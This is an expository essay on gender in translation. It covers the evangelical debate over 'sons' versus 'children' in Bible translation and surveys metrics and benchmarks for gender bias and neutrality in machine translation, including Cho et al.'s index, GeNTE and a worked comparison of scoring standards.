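The dispute is about whether the English should keep the masculine "sons"; nobody in it thinks the blessing leaves out women who make peace. According to the translators' notes in Open Bible Data, the Greek word can refer to offspring of both sexes, and it refers to adults. SIL, an organisation that supports Bible translators, offers both "sons" and "children" as translations. On this reading, "sons" is only the usual Greek way to describe a mixed group, and "children" expresses the meaning.

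In *A Response to Mark Strauss' Evaluation of the Colorado Springs Translation Guidelines* (1998), the theologian Wayne Grudem argues that *huioi* should normally remain "sons", because a writer who wanted to leave gender open could have used another Greek word, *tekna* ("children"). Strauss, a biblical scholar who defends inclusive translations, had replied that Paul switches between the two words in Romans 8 as if they were interchangeable. Grudem answers that English translations of that chapter also use both "sons" and "children", and that nobody concludes these mean the same thing.

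Grudem is right that it matters what else the writer could have written. But this test shows only that *huioi* and *tekna* differ, and the difference need not be gender. If *huioi* suggests grown offspring, the difference may be age or standing. "Sons" also recalls "Son of God", the title the Gospel gives Jesus, and "children" weakens that echo. A translator could therefore have good reasons to keep "sons" that don't depend on whether the peacemakers are men.

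Grudem also separates what a verse says from the people it applies to. He observes that the parable of the prodigal son is about a son but also applies to daughters, just as the parable of the lost coin is about a woman but also applies to men. This distinction is convincing for parables, where the author has created a character with a gender. It is less helpful for Matthew 5:9, where "sons" describes the peacemakers themselves, some of whom are women.

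A literal translation can also mislead English readers if "sons" makes them think that a saying leaves out women. The New Testament scholar Craig Blomberg reports in the Denver Journal that well-educated adults in churches using the NIV had asked him why Proverbs speaks only to men or sons. Working Preacher, a website for clergy, calls the Greek phrase "male-centric" but defends "children of God" as an appropriate choice for preaching, because all Christians are called children of God.

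### The New Revised Standard Version and the Colorado Springs Guidelines

The New Revised Standard Version (NRSV) of 1989 was one of the first major English Bibles to use inclusive language throughout, such as "children of God" in Matthew 5:9. Bruce Metzger, who chaired its translators, wrote in the preface that English's bias towards the masculine can obscure the meaning of the original. The churches that commissioned the version had asked the translators to remove masculine wording from references to men and women, but not to alter passages that reflect ancient patriarchal culture.

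Conflict broke out in 1997 over an inclusive edition of the NIV. On 27 May, twelve evangelical leaders, including Grudem and the theologian Vern Poythress, met in Colorado Springs and drew up guidelines for translating gendered words. Under the guidelines, the Greek *huioi* ("sons") should not become "children" or "sons and daughters", though Grudem stresses that this rule allows for unusual exceptions. However, CBE International's critical article *Analyzing the Colorado Springs Guidelines for Translation of Gender-Related Language* quotes a note that the Hebrew *banim*, literally "sons", often does mean "children".

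The two sides of the dispute over gender-inclusive Bible translation were closer than they seemed. In his printed debate with Osborne, *Do Inclusive-Language Bibles Distort Scripture?*, Grudem calls "all people" an improvement on "all men" in John 12:32, since the Greek has no word for "men" there. He also accepts "a person is justified by faith" in Romans. In *The Gender-Neutral Bible Controversy* (2000), Poythress and Grudem list other changes they consider permissible, such as "the one who" for "he who", but they reject changes that remove men from historical passages and parables.

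The guidelines also changed in response to evidence. They at first ruled out "brothers and sisters" for *adelphoi*, literally "brothers". Christianity Today (1997) reports that their supporters then studied Greek writing outside the Bible, found that the plural could cover both sexes, and revised the rule. The revision fits Grudem's reasoning about alternatives, since Greek had no common neutral word for siblings as it had *tekna* for children. It also shows that whether a masculine form was generic is partly a factual question, which can be settled by looking at how speakers used it.

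The largest remaining disagreement concerned the generic "he". In Revelation 3:20, Jesus promises to come in to anyone who opens the door "and eat with him" in the older Revised Standard Version. The NRSV has "with you", and the inclusive NIV had "with them". Grudem objects that the reader loses the picture of Jesus eating with one believer. By his count, the NRSV dropped or changed "he", "him" or "his" more than 3,400 times, and he argues that so many changes shift the emphasis of the whole Bible from individuals to groups.

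Grudem fairly objects to changes in grammatical number. A system that makes a sentence plural to avoid "he" may pass a test of neutrality and still change the meaning. Blomberg grants that such changes lose a little meaning, but thinks Poythress and Grudem greatly overestimate the loss, since few readers would take "blessed are those who" to exclude individuals. Singular "they" avoids most of the problem for readers who are used to it.

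Grudem's argument about Genesis does concern gender. In Genesis 5:2, God names the human race *adam*, the Hebrew word that is also the name of the first man. Grudem counts 13 places in the first four chapters and the opening of the fifth where the word refers to a male, and concludes that "man" is a better translation than "humankind" because it keeps the male overtones. One can accept that the Hebrew links the human race to the first man without accepting his further view that the name hints at male leadership. "Humankind" hides this link, but a footnote could explain it.

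### Carson's reply and the problem of changing usage

D. A. Carson, also a conservative New Testament scholar, took the other side in *The Inclusive-Language Debate* (1998). His central argument is that languages organise gender differently, so a masculine form in Greek or Hebrew does not necessarily require one in English. Hebrew, for example, has different words for "you" when addressing a man or a woman. English translators routinely drop that distinction, and nobody accuses them of muting anything. Carson later observed that the ESV, which Poythress and Grudem endorse, makes inclusive changes of its own. In Matthew 7:9, it replaces the Revised Standard Version's "what man of you" with "which one of you".

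Carson did not advocate neutral wording everywhere. Poythress, who reviewed his book for World Magazine (1998), acknowledged that Carson criticised some of the new renderings. Poythress worried that inclusive versions sometimes lose nuances of the original. The two men therefore agreed that translators should preserve meaning, but disagreed about how much of it lies in the masculine forms.

They also disagreed about English. Carson thought that the generic "he" was becoming hard to use, and Poythress and Grudem argued in an appendix to their book that he lacked evidence. Grudem had collected examples from the press of 1996 and 1997, such as a *USA Today* sentence about a student "who pays his own way", and asked whether women at college really thought that sentence left them out. He and Poythress gave such ordinary usage more weight than psychological experiments, which they criticised for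 presenting sentences out of context.

Their preference for real usage is sensible, but usage has since shifted away from their position. Grudem cited the 1994 Associated Press stylebook in support of "his", and in 2017 the agency began to accept singular "they" in some cases. In her foreword to their book, the linguist Valerie Becker Makkai wrote that ordinary speakers, not scholars, decide which forms a language keeps, and she doubted that reforms pushed by activists would last. By her principle, the question should be settled by how English speakers use "he" now, however the change began.

 

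Grant Osborne, who argued against Grudem in the printed debate, saw the quarrel as a choice between two theories of translation rather than a matter of gender. Formal equivalence keeps the original wording and grammar as far as the result stays understandable, while functional equivalence aims to express the same meaning in the new language's normal forms. "Sons" fits the first theory more naturally and "children" the second. But the theories don't settle every case. In Hebrews 12:7, a later revision of the NIV replaced a son disciplined by "his father" with children disciplined by "their parents". An article in Christianity Today objected that the Greek word is *pater*, "father". The verse compares this discipline with God's treatment of believers as sons, so "parents" weakens the comparison, and even a translator who cares only about meaning has reason to keep "father".

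### Norms in the source and receiving cultures

Translation scholars have terms for this conflict. Gideon Toury's *Descriptive Translation Studies and Beyond* (1995) describes a basic choice between following the norms of the source text and its culture ("adequacy") and following those of the receiving culture ("acceptability"). Real translations mix the two. A Bible, for example, may keep "sons" in one verse and use "brothers and sisters" in the next.

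Toury's norms are regularities in what translators do, backed by the approval or criticism they can expect. An evaluator can study these norms as facts about a community. The best evidence is how human translators into the target language handle similar texts, which may differ from how people write in that language when they are not translating. The evidence may also show more than one norm. For example, English-speaking churches that use the NRSV and those that use the ESV expect different translations of the same Greek word.

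Andrew Chesterman's *Memes of Translation* (1997) separates readers' expectations about what a translation should look like from the norms that govern translators' work. Under those norms, translators should be accountable to the people involved, make communication succeed, and keep an appropriate relation between the translation and its source, which depends on the kind of text and its purpose. A translation can therefore meet readers' expectations and still misrepresent its source.

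### Deciding whether to carry a convention over

An evaluator can ask the following questions about a gendered form in the source:

1. Did the writer have another ordinary way to say it? If not, the form is probably only grammar.
2. Does anything else in the text depend on it, such as a contrast with women, a comparison or a play on words?
3. Did it include women in practice at the time? The grammar alone may not answer this.
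4. Would the closest form in the target language tell readers more about gender than the original told its readers?
5. Is the translation meant to record what someone said, or to do a job of its own for new readers?

The French constitution of 1848 shows why the third question matters. It gave the vote to *tous les Français* aged 21 or over. The masculine plural can include women, but here it meant only men, since French women could not vote until the 1940s. "All French people" would wrongly imply that the law included women, so "all Frenchmen" is the better translation. In a current French law, the same words include women and should become "all French citizens", so a system needs more than the phrase itself to choose the right translation.

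A translator may need extra words to keep a character's sexist speech sexist. If a character in an English novel says that a doctor must know his own mind and a nurse must know her place, the pronouns make the remark sexist. In Hungarian, using the genderless *ő* or leaving the pronouns out would make the character sound merely bossy, so the translator may have to add the words for "man" and "woman" to keep the meaning. If the narrator mentions an unnamed doctor on the next page, the character's prejudice is not evidence of that doctor's gender.

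A translated job advertisement has to suit its readers. When an English company advertises for an "engineer", the German *Ingenieur* on its own follows an older convention, but it may suggest that the company wants a man. German employers usually add *(m/w/d)*, for male, female or diverse, and German equality law generally forbids them to advertise for one gender only. The translator should add these letters too, even though nothing in the English corresponds to them. But a historian translating a German advertisement from 1955 that asked for a man should keep that requirement, because the purpose is to record what the employer wanted.

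## Measuring outputs against gender neutrality and parity

Anyone who compares translations with a workforce, a survey or a language's conventions has to choose whose workforce, opinions or usage to compare them with. Two normative standards avoid that choice: neutrality, under which a translation adds no gender that the source didn't give, and parity between masculine and feminine forms.

Neutrality and parity are different aims, although a system that writes "he" for every doctor fails both. A reader can check neutrality in a single sentence, but parity can only be measured across a collection of translations. If a system turns *ő egy orvos* into "he is a doctor" half the time and "she is a doctor" the other half, it achieves perfect parity but adds a gender to every sentence. If another system writes "they" in 90 percent of cases and "he" in the rest, it is close to neutral, but its gendered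 outputs are all masculine. Parity can't be measured for a system that always writes "they", because it has no gendered outputs.

### The Korean test

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of neutrality in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*. Korean has words for "he" and "she", but speakers can also use the gender-neutral *kyay* for someone their own age or younger, for example when asking about a person whose gender they don't know. Cho and colleagues argue that when a system translates *kyay* as "he" because of the job that follows, the output is not fully correct, introduces a social prejudice and may offend users who expect fairer treatment. They considered "the person is" the best English wording. They wanted systems to avoid guessing hastily when nothing in the sentence indicates gender, but did not ask for training texts to mention men and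 women equally often.

They collected 735 occupations from a government employment website and 324 positive or negative descriptions, such as "kind". They left out occupations that reveal gender, such as *haynye*, a woman diver, and descriptions about looks, wealth or education. They put each of the 1,059 items into short sentences about a person, using either the informal *kyay* or the more formal *ku salam*, with or without a polite ending, which makes 1,059 × 2 × 2 = 4,236 sentences.

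The score for a set of sentences is

*P* = √(*pw* × *pm* + *pn*)

where *pw*, *pm* and *pn* are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations, which add up to 1. Three cases show how it behaves:

- If every output is neutral, *P* = √(0 × 0 + 1) = 1.
- If half are feminine and half masculine, *P* = √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0) = 0.5.
- If all have the same gender, *P* = √(1 × 0 + 0) = 0.

For the informal sentences, 20.25 percent of Google Translate's outputs were feminine and none were neutral, so 79.75 percent were masculine. That gives √(0.2025 × 0.7975) = 0.4019, which matches the published 0.4018 apart from rounding.

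Cho and colleagues calculated the score for seven overlapping sets of sentences and averaged the results. Google Translate got 0.2992, Naver Papago 0.2499 and Kakao's translator 0.1184. (Google's seven published scores average 0.2997, a negligible difference.) All three did worse than choosing between "he" and "she" by coin toss, which would score about 0.5. Neutral outputs made up less than half a percent of every set, so the differences between the systems mostly reflect how often each wrote "she".

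The formal sentences had the lowest scores. *Ku salam* literally means "the person", so a word-for-word translation would have been neutral, but Google Translate used the masculine for more than 99 percent of these sentences and the feminine for none. Cho and colleagues suspect that the formal writing in the training data, such as news and technical reports, is more often about men.

### Why a higher score can mean more stereotyping

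Cho and colleagues distinguish the effect of volume (the training text mentions men more) from the effect of social prejudice (the text links certain words with one gender). Prejudice can partly hide the effect of volume. A system that writes "he" for everyone scores 0. If it then switches to "she" for nurses, hairdressers and every other job that people associate with women, until half the jobs are feminine, its score rises to 0.5. A system that chose between "he" and "she" at random would get the same score, but this one repeats a stereotype about every job on the list.

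The results for occupations show a milder version of this. Google Translate scored 0.2547 and Papago 0.2209, so Google was closer to parity overall and appears less biased. But Papago's pronouns followed stereotypes less closely. Google used "he" for engineers and professors and "she" for fashion designers and hairdressers, while Papago often used "she" for researchers and engineers and "he" for jobs in cooking. Cho and colleagues guessed that Naver had adjusted Papago to reduce bias.

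An evaluator who wants parity has to check it within each job as well as across all jobs. A system that always gives the same gender for a job cannot pass the first check. It can pass the second only by making some jobs feminine and others masculine, most easily by following stereotypes. Sampling many translations of the same sentence, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues do, at least shows whether the model's probabilities for a job are balanced between genders.

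Another weakness of the formula is that it combines neutrality and parity in one number. *P* is (1 + *pn*) / 2 when the gendered outputs are evenly split and √*pn* when they are all masculine.

| Share of neutral outputs | Score if the rest are all masculine | Score if the rest are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

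A system that writes "they" a quarter of the time and "he" otherwise gets the same score as one that uses "he" and "she" equally often. Once 80 percent of outputs are neutral, the score is almost the same whether the rest are all masculine or half feminine. Cho and colleagues used the square root to soften the penalty for gendered outputs, since systems in 2019 produced almost nothing else. For a system that often writes "they", an evaluator should report neutral outputs separately, as in the workforce comparison.

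### Prior bias in language models

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measure "prior bias", a model's preference for one gender when the source contains no clue. They replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Models translated the sentences into Italian, and a program identified the gender of the job title. Prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine among the titles whose gender the program could detect, so parity would be 50:50.

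The study compares three related models of equal size. All three are decoder-only models, the design behind most chatbots, and they translate by continuing the text of a prompt. Llama2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of translation instructions and good responses to them.

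| | Llama2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine share, no gender clue | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Correct for women, with a clue | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Correct for men, with a clue | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Correct for both "he" and "she" versions | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |

The last row uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right. A model that infers gender from the job instead of the pronoun will fail every pair.

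The extra training on translations barely changed these figures. Instruction tuning lowered the masculine share by about ten points and nearly tripled the number of correct pairs. In Llama2, 73 percent of the correct pairs involved jobs that people associate with women, because the model rarely used feminine forms for stereotypically male jobs. In TowerInstruct, the split was almost even. But accuracy for men fell, and the model still used masculine forms for three out of four people when the text gave no clue to their gender.

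It isn't clear which part of instruction tuning helped. Manna and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences the next word a model produces. The weight on "she" rose most during the extra training on translations, before the outputs improved. They infer that instruction tuning taught the model to use a clue it had already learned to detect, but acknowledge that attention is only correlational evidence.

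Prior bias measures parity but not neutrality, because the calculation leaves out translations in which the program detects no gender. Some of these are failed translations, but others could be successful neutral wordings. A model that worded nine sentences in ten without gender and used the masculine in the tenth could therefore have a masculine prior bias of 100 percent. Manna and colleagues hold that no output is correct or incorrect when the source gives no clue to gender. By the standard of neutrality, however, both *lo sviluppatore* and *la sviluppatrice* are errors when the developer is referred to as "they" in the English.

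### The Basque benchmarks

The Basque sentences used above for the comparison with workforce shares also suit a test of parity, because they never give the workers' gender. Murillo and colleagues made them from WinoMT by translating the English with GPT-4o, correcting the results by hand, and changing details such as currencies and emergency numbers. English sentences that differed only in "he" or "she" became identical in Basque, so the researchers removed the duplicates.

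The masculine preference described above had few exceptions. There were only ten cases in which a system used the feminine for a job more than twice as often as the workforce share would suggest, and most of those were mistranslations or ambiguous words. One system, MADLAD-400, often translated *ertzain* (a Basque police officer) as *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force, which is a feminine noun but doesn't describe a woman.

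A test that counts gendered words can mistake grammatical gender for a person's gender. Spanish *la persona* ("the person") is a feminine noun, but it can refer to a man. A program that classifies by the article would count a good neutral translation as feminine, which would make a system look closer to parity than it is and hide its neutrality. The Basque test has only masculine and feminine categories, which Murillo and colleagues list among its limitations.

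Their second benchmark, FLORES+Gender, covers translation into Basque rather than from it, and tests whether systems translate sentences about women and men equally well. It has 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences, each in a masculine and a feminine version. The Basque translations rarely show which version they came from, so the test compares their overall quality, using automatic scores for how closely they match a reference translation.

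Most gaps were too small to distinguish from chance. The Basque service Batua did slightly better on the masculine versions when translating from Spanish, while the open model NLLB-200 did better on the feminine ones when translating from English, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Three systems, including NLLB-200, handled Spanish masculine generics such as *los parisinos* ("Parisians") better than their feminine counterparts, probably because the masculine forms are more common in training text. NLLB-200 also favoured masculine forms when translating out of Basque. A system can thus translate sentences about men and women about equally well and still choose the masculine most of the time when it has to supply a gender.

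### What parity costs

Parity gives men and women the same chance of being misgendered, but it can make misgendering far more common. If 90 percent of the people in a job are women, a system that always writes "she" misgenders 10 of every 100 people, while one that chooses "he" or "she" at random with equal odds misgenders about 50.

An even spread of genders has some value when a system must choose a gender, but little when it can write "they". Cho and colleagues recommend using neutral pronouns where they are available and otherwise using each gender as equally as possible. They describe guaranteed neutral wording as the final goal, "rather than a half-half guess".

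### Tests of neutral translation

*Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) notes that many languages with grammatical gender lack widely accepted neutral conventions. This made it hard for early researchers to find a neutral form to test. The paper's experiments therefore used artificial endings that no reader would accept in a finished text, such as *entrenadorW_END* for "trainer" in Spanish, with gender unspecified.

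*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023) introduced GeNTE, a test of gender-neutral translation from English into Italian using ordinary words. Half of its 1,500 European Parliament sentences leave gender open in English and should do the same in Italian, while the rest give a gender that the Italian should keep. The neutral half includes English masculine generics, such as "It is up to an accused employer to prove his innocence." Professional translators wrote a neutral version of each Italian sentence where they could. The Parliament's own translations had used gendered forms in 97.2 percent of cases. According to *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), the test's creators made sure that a neutral translation was feasible for each person whose gender the English leaves open, so Italian grammar does not prevent a system from succeeding.

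Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the test to Spanish, German and Greek, creating a 6,000-entry version called mGeNTE. They gave the sentences to five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model first labelled the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translated it to match. GPT-4o judged the translations, after agreeing with human annotators on 92 percent of a sample of 1,000. It counted a translation as neutral only if the wording left every person's gender open.

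The models labelled the sentences well, averaging between 0.88 and 0.94 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Their translations were much less reliable. They consistently kept the gender when the English gave one, but they often wrote a gendered translation of a sentence they had just labelled neutral, in many cases more than half the time. Qwen did best overall, and Italian and Greek were the hardest languages. Adding guidelines on neutral wording to the prompt helped, especially with the larger models.

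Savoldi and colleagues examined which parts of the input influenced Qwen and found that it seemed to label a sentence as gendered if it contained a word like "she", and as neutral otherwise. This shortcut works on a test made of single sentences, which would explain the good labels. In a longer text, a model that relied on it would miss a "she" two sentences earlier.

A count of neutral outputs can mislead as well, because some words happen to have one form for everyone. Spanish *fuerte* ("strong") describes a man or a woman. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, allow for this by comparing pairs of English sentences. In "'You're stubborn,' I said to him", the stubborn person is a man. In "'I'm stubborn,' I said to him", the person's gender is open. They then calculate

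neutral response = share of neutral translations when gender is open − share when gender is given

In Spanish, an average of 39 percent of the translations were neutral even when the English specified a gender, compared with 19 percent in Czech and Icelandic. A raw count of neutral translations would have overstated the systems' neutrality in Spanish, because Spanish vocabulary happens to make some translations neutral.

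When the source had "I" or "you", none of the 21 systems changed its share of neutral translations by more than 3 points in any of the three languages. When it had singular "they", five systems translated neutrally more often. Claude 3.5 had the largest increase, from 22 to 40 percent in Icelandic, where it mostly wrote double endings, which offer only a masculine and a feminine form. One other system in Icelandic and three in Czech increased by 7 or 8 points, and none did in Spanish. Singular "they" apparently signals some systems to translate neutrally, while "I" does not, although it also leaves gender open. That signal is missing from a large share of real cases, such as the speakers in the *ConGA* sentences.

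*GENDEROUS* (2025) also reports that translation systems and language models mostly chose masculine forms for people of unspecified gender in Greek, German and Spanish, though less so in Dutch. Asking for alternatives produced more neutral translations in all four languages. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may do better. But in one test, models could recognise the need for neutrality and still not meet it, which suggests that developers will have to train for it.

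Developers use quality estimation programs to score translations without a human reference. *FairQE* (2026) tested these programs separately for parity and neutrality. When the English had no gender clue, they scored masculine translations above feminine ones for most of the language pairs. They also didn't favour neutral translations enough over gendered ones, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring output could discard a neutral translation that the model had produced. The corrected method in *FairQE* came closest to parity in four of six language pairs, and a second version of it did best on neutrality in all three pairs tested. Developers have good reason to measure both parity and neutrality, because fixing one does not automatically fix the other.

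### Gender that the context supplies

A system that always avoids gender would pass a test made only of ambiguous sentences, but it would make many translations less accurate. Cho and colleagues recognized this problem. If a Korean speaker begins "To tell you one thing about her", the pronoun that follows should be "she", and a rule that turned every pronoun into "the person" would lose the gender the speaker had given.

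Making a sentence gender-neutral can remove much of its meaning, as one example from mGeNTE shows. A member of the European Parliament says that "we women are those who suffer most in war zones". The translators had to write neutral versions of gendered sentences like this one so that the test could compare the two. One German version has only "we", which turns a claim about women into a claim about whoever is speaking. Some of the Spanish versions keep the meaning with "people of feminine gender", which is wordy and still states the gender.

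*FairTranslate* (2025), an English–French test, found that language models tended to make every sentence neutral when the prompt mentioned neutral forms. The prompt also needed an instruction to use the ordinary feminine or masculine form where a neutral one was not called for.

Defenders of neutrality reply that their standard doesn't require this, because it applies only to people whose gender the source leaves open. GeNTE and the paired sentences of Dawkins and colleagues both measure whether a system can distinguish these people from those whose gender the source specifies. This answers the objection to the standard, but not to every test of it. A system that always writes "the person" gets full marks on Cho's index, because none of the index's sentences contains a pronoun that settles gender. An evaluator should therefore never report a neutrality score without a second score for people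 whose gender is known.

Words other than pronouns can also be clues to a person's gender. Google Translate once rendered a Korean sentence about someone menstruating as "He's on a period." A system that chose pronouns at random to achieve parity would make the same mistake half the time. Using "they" would be a smaller fault, because most readers would infer the person's gender themselves.

### Whether neutral wording reads naturally

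Neutral translations are often longer than gendered ones. In GeNTE's ambiguous sentences, the neutral Italian versions are about 9 percent longer on average. For example, "my colleagues" becomes *le persone con cui lavoro* ("the people I work with"). Critics say such phrases draw attention to themselves and ordinary speakers don't talk like that.

*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* reports a survey of 98 people who compared gendered and neutral Italian translations. They preferred the neutral one in 42.5 percent of responses, found the two equivalent in 36.5 percent and preferred the gendered one in 21 percent. They mostly accepted somewhat longer rewordings, but liked neutral versions less when the meaning or tone changed. The researchers suspect that many respondents favoured inclusive language on principle, and an online questionnaire about neutral wording may well attract such people. Respondents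 preferred neutral wording in formal situations, so the survey is decent evidence that it can work in a parliamentary report but weak evidence that it can work in a text message.

Neutral wording can also change what a sentence claims. Another mGeNTE sentence begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". One professional's neutral Spanish version starts *Hay pensionistas que están a favor* ("There are pensioners who are in favour"), which would be true even if only two pensioners agreed. Neutrality doesn't require this change, since another version, *las personas pensionistas*, avoids the masculine article and keeps the claim. A test that checks only for gendered words would pass both versions.

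### Languages that make it difficult

Some objections concern the language itself. Czech and Icelandic have a neuter gender, but speakers don't usually use it for people. *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024) calls doing so ungrammatical but suggests it may still be better than misgendering someone. Many readers would disagree, because describing a person with a form meant for things can also be insulting.

Difficulty varies between sentences as well as between languages. One of the hardest GeNTE sentences says that a politician "has a sister who is a Commissioner". Two of three translators gave up on a neutral version, and the third wrote that she "is closely related" to a member of the Commission. But "sister" gives the person's gender, so the neutrality standard doesn't require a neutral version. Neutral wording is needed where the English is already neutral, and the translators found many solutions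 for those sentences. When all three reworded a sentence, their Italian versions were identical only about 14 percent of the time. This variety is encouraging for translators but makes scoring harder, since a good translation may match none of the references.

People who want inclusive language also disagree about whether to leave gender out. *Participatory Research as a Path to Community-Informed, Gender-Fair Machine Translation* (2023) describes a workshop on German in which the participants who voted split evenly between neutral wording and forms that explicitly include every gender. One group preferred a system with an additional grammatical gender because it wanted to include gender rather than omit it. Another wanted neutral wording, at least as a final stage, so that a translation would not reveal someone's gender identity against their wishes.

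Both concerns are reasonable, but only the second applies to a source that leaves gender open. The study warns that the additional gender might wrongly assign an identity when the original was neutral. A form that marks someone as non-binary adds information, just as "he" does. It suits a text about a person known to be non-binary, where replacing it with a neutral form would make that person's identity less visible.

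Cho and colleagues partly accept the objection that neutrality flattens differences between cultures. They write that in some sense "a well-biased translator is a well-performing translator" because it reflects such differences, but they still want less gender bias wherever a sentence doesn't require gender. Their Korean example supports this position even for someone who thinks translations should mirror a culture. Korean speakers have words for "she" and "he", and someone who says *kyay* uses neither. Leaving the person's gender open is itself a Korean convention, and an English translation with "they" follows it more closely than one with "he".

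## Scoring the same outputs by each standard

Applying each standard to the same translations shows where the verdicts differ. The following example is invented. A test has 300 Hungarian sentences of the type *ő egy orvos*, 100 each about a nurse, an accountant and an engineer, and none of them gives the person's gender. In this imaginary country, women are 90 percent of nurses, 60 percent of accountants and 15 percent of engineers. Five systems translate the sentences into English:

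- Always "he" uses the same pronoun for everyone.
- Majority writes "she" for every nurse and accountant and "he" for every engineer.
- Proportional chooses at random in line with the workforce, so it writes "she" for about 90 of the 100 nurses.
- Coin toss chooses "he" or "she" at random with equal odds.
- Always "they" gives nobody a gender.

In the table, "wrong guesses" is how often the pronoun would fail to match a worker drawn at random from the same job. For nurses, the proportional system is expected to guess wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of the time. "Workforce gap" is the average distance, in percentage points, between the share of "she" for a job and the share of women in it. The workforce score is *B* from Farkas and Németh, which is 0 for a system that makes as few wrong guesses as possible. The neutrality index from Cho and colleagues runs from 0, when every output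 has the same gender, to 1, when every output is neutral. Figures for the two random systems are expected values.

| System | Wrong guesses | "She" overall | Workforce gap | Workforce score | Index, all sentences pooled | Index, averaged over jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 55% | 0% | 55 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 21.7% | 66.7% | 21.7 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Proportional | 30.5% | 55% | 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
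| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 28.3 | 2.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always "they" | no gender given | no gender given | cannot be rated | cannot be rated | 1 | 1 |

Each system is the best by some standard. Among the systems that guess, the majority system makes the fewest wrong guesses. The proportional system reproduces the workforce's gender proportions, the coin toss achieves parity within each job, and "they" is neutral. The system that always uses "he" comes last in most columns, but a Spanish system that always used the masculine would follow the masculine generic convention perfectly.

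The majority system gets the most contradictory results. Its workforce score is perfect, but its neutrality index, calculated job by job, is 0, as bad as that of the system that always uses "he". Both formulas are sound, but they measure different things. *B* counts avoidable wrong guesses, and this system makes none. The index falls as the pronouns for a job become more one-sided, and this system uses only one pronoun for each job.

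The coin toss is ideal by the standard of parity, but its workforce score of 2.19 is much closer to the score for always "he" than to the proportional system's. The coin toss scores 4 for nurses, 0.25 for accountants and 2.33 for engineers. Always "he" scores 8, 0.5 and 0 for the same jobs, so nearly all of its average comes from nurses, and it would have a perfect workforce score on a test of engineers alone.

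"They" has no workforce score because there is no guess to compare with a worker. An evaluator who includes it in the formula anyway can get almost any result. If "they" counts as never wrong, *B* is −1 for each job, which is better than the supposed best possible system. If it counts as always wrong, *B* averages 5.39, nearly twice as bad as always writing "he". Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues leave neutral outputs out of their calculation, partly because labour statistics have no neutral category. This made little difference in their test, where on average fewer than 15 percent of outputs kept the person's gender open, but it would discard most of the outputs of a system that usually writes "they".

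### How real systems compare

Real systems are most like one that always writes "he", with a few stereotyped exceptions. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) tested translation of job titles from Turkish into English and found feminine pronouns in 1.11 percent of Google's outputs, 1.18 percent of Amazon's, 3.83 percent of Microsoft's and 5.07 percent of Systran's. The systems consistently wrote "she" for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians. Women made up 31.78 percent of the workforce in Turkey and 47 percent in the United States, so all four systems used "she" far too rarely by either country's figure. A system that wrote "she" 40 percent of the time would use it too often by the Turkish figure but too rarely by the American one.

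The majority and proportional systems could be the same model, with the first searching for the most likely output and the second sampling. Roberts and colleagues compared the two methods in German-to-English translation, using systems of equal overall quality. Where a human translator had written "she", the sampling system did so 35 percent of the time and the searching system only 4 percent. But they had to cut the searching system's training very short to make the quality equal. With full training, searching scored 14 points higher than sampling on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A developer who samples to get proportional pronouns may therefore get worse sentences, unless the system samples only the gender.

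### How pooling changes the verdict

When an evaluator pools all 300 sentences, the majority system's neutrality index rises from 0 to 0.47, close to that of the coin toss. The system writes "she" for 200 people and "he" for 100, which looks fairly balanced if the evaluator ignores who those people are.

Pooling can never lower this index, and a little algebra shows why. Because the three shares add up to 1, the quantity under the square root can be rewritten:

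*pw* × *pm* + *pn* = (1 − *pw*) × (1 − *pm*)

The index is therefore the geometric mean of two shares: the share of outputs that aren't feminine and the share that aren't masculine. For a given total, a geometric mean is highest when its two parts are equal. Pooling a job that is all "she" with one that is all "he" makes the shares more equal and raises the index, although no translation has changed.

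The result also depends on how an evaluator divides the sentences. If half the sentences about each job were polite, the majority system would score 0.47 on each half when the sentences were divided by politeness, but 0 when they were divided by job. Cho and colleagues recognise that a system with fixed answers can do well on one division and badly on another, and they report several sets partly for this reason.

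Workforce comparisons have the same weakness. The majority system adds 10 women among the nurses and 40 among the accountants, but removes all 15 from the engineers. Overall, it seems to favour women because it writes "she" 11.7 points more often than the workforce share of 55 percent. A system that used the nurses' proportions for engineers and the engineers' for nurses would match the overall 55 percent exactly, yet it would be wrong 68 percent of the time, more often than a system that always wrote "he".

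This happens with real outputs too. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compared all of each system's outputs together with labour statistics. Of the six systems, the larger of two NLLB translation models had the best masculine score in both French (0.63) and Greek (0.38). They also correlated each system's share of feminine forms with the share of women across 59 groups of jobs. By that measure, the same model came fourth in French (0.41) and last in Greek (0.21). It used the masculine less than the others did, but it often used feminine forms for the wrong jobs. An evaluator who published only one of these figures could therefore use workforce statistics to call it either the best system or one of the worst.

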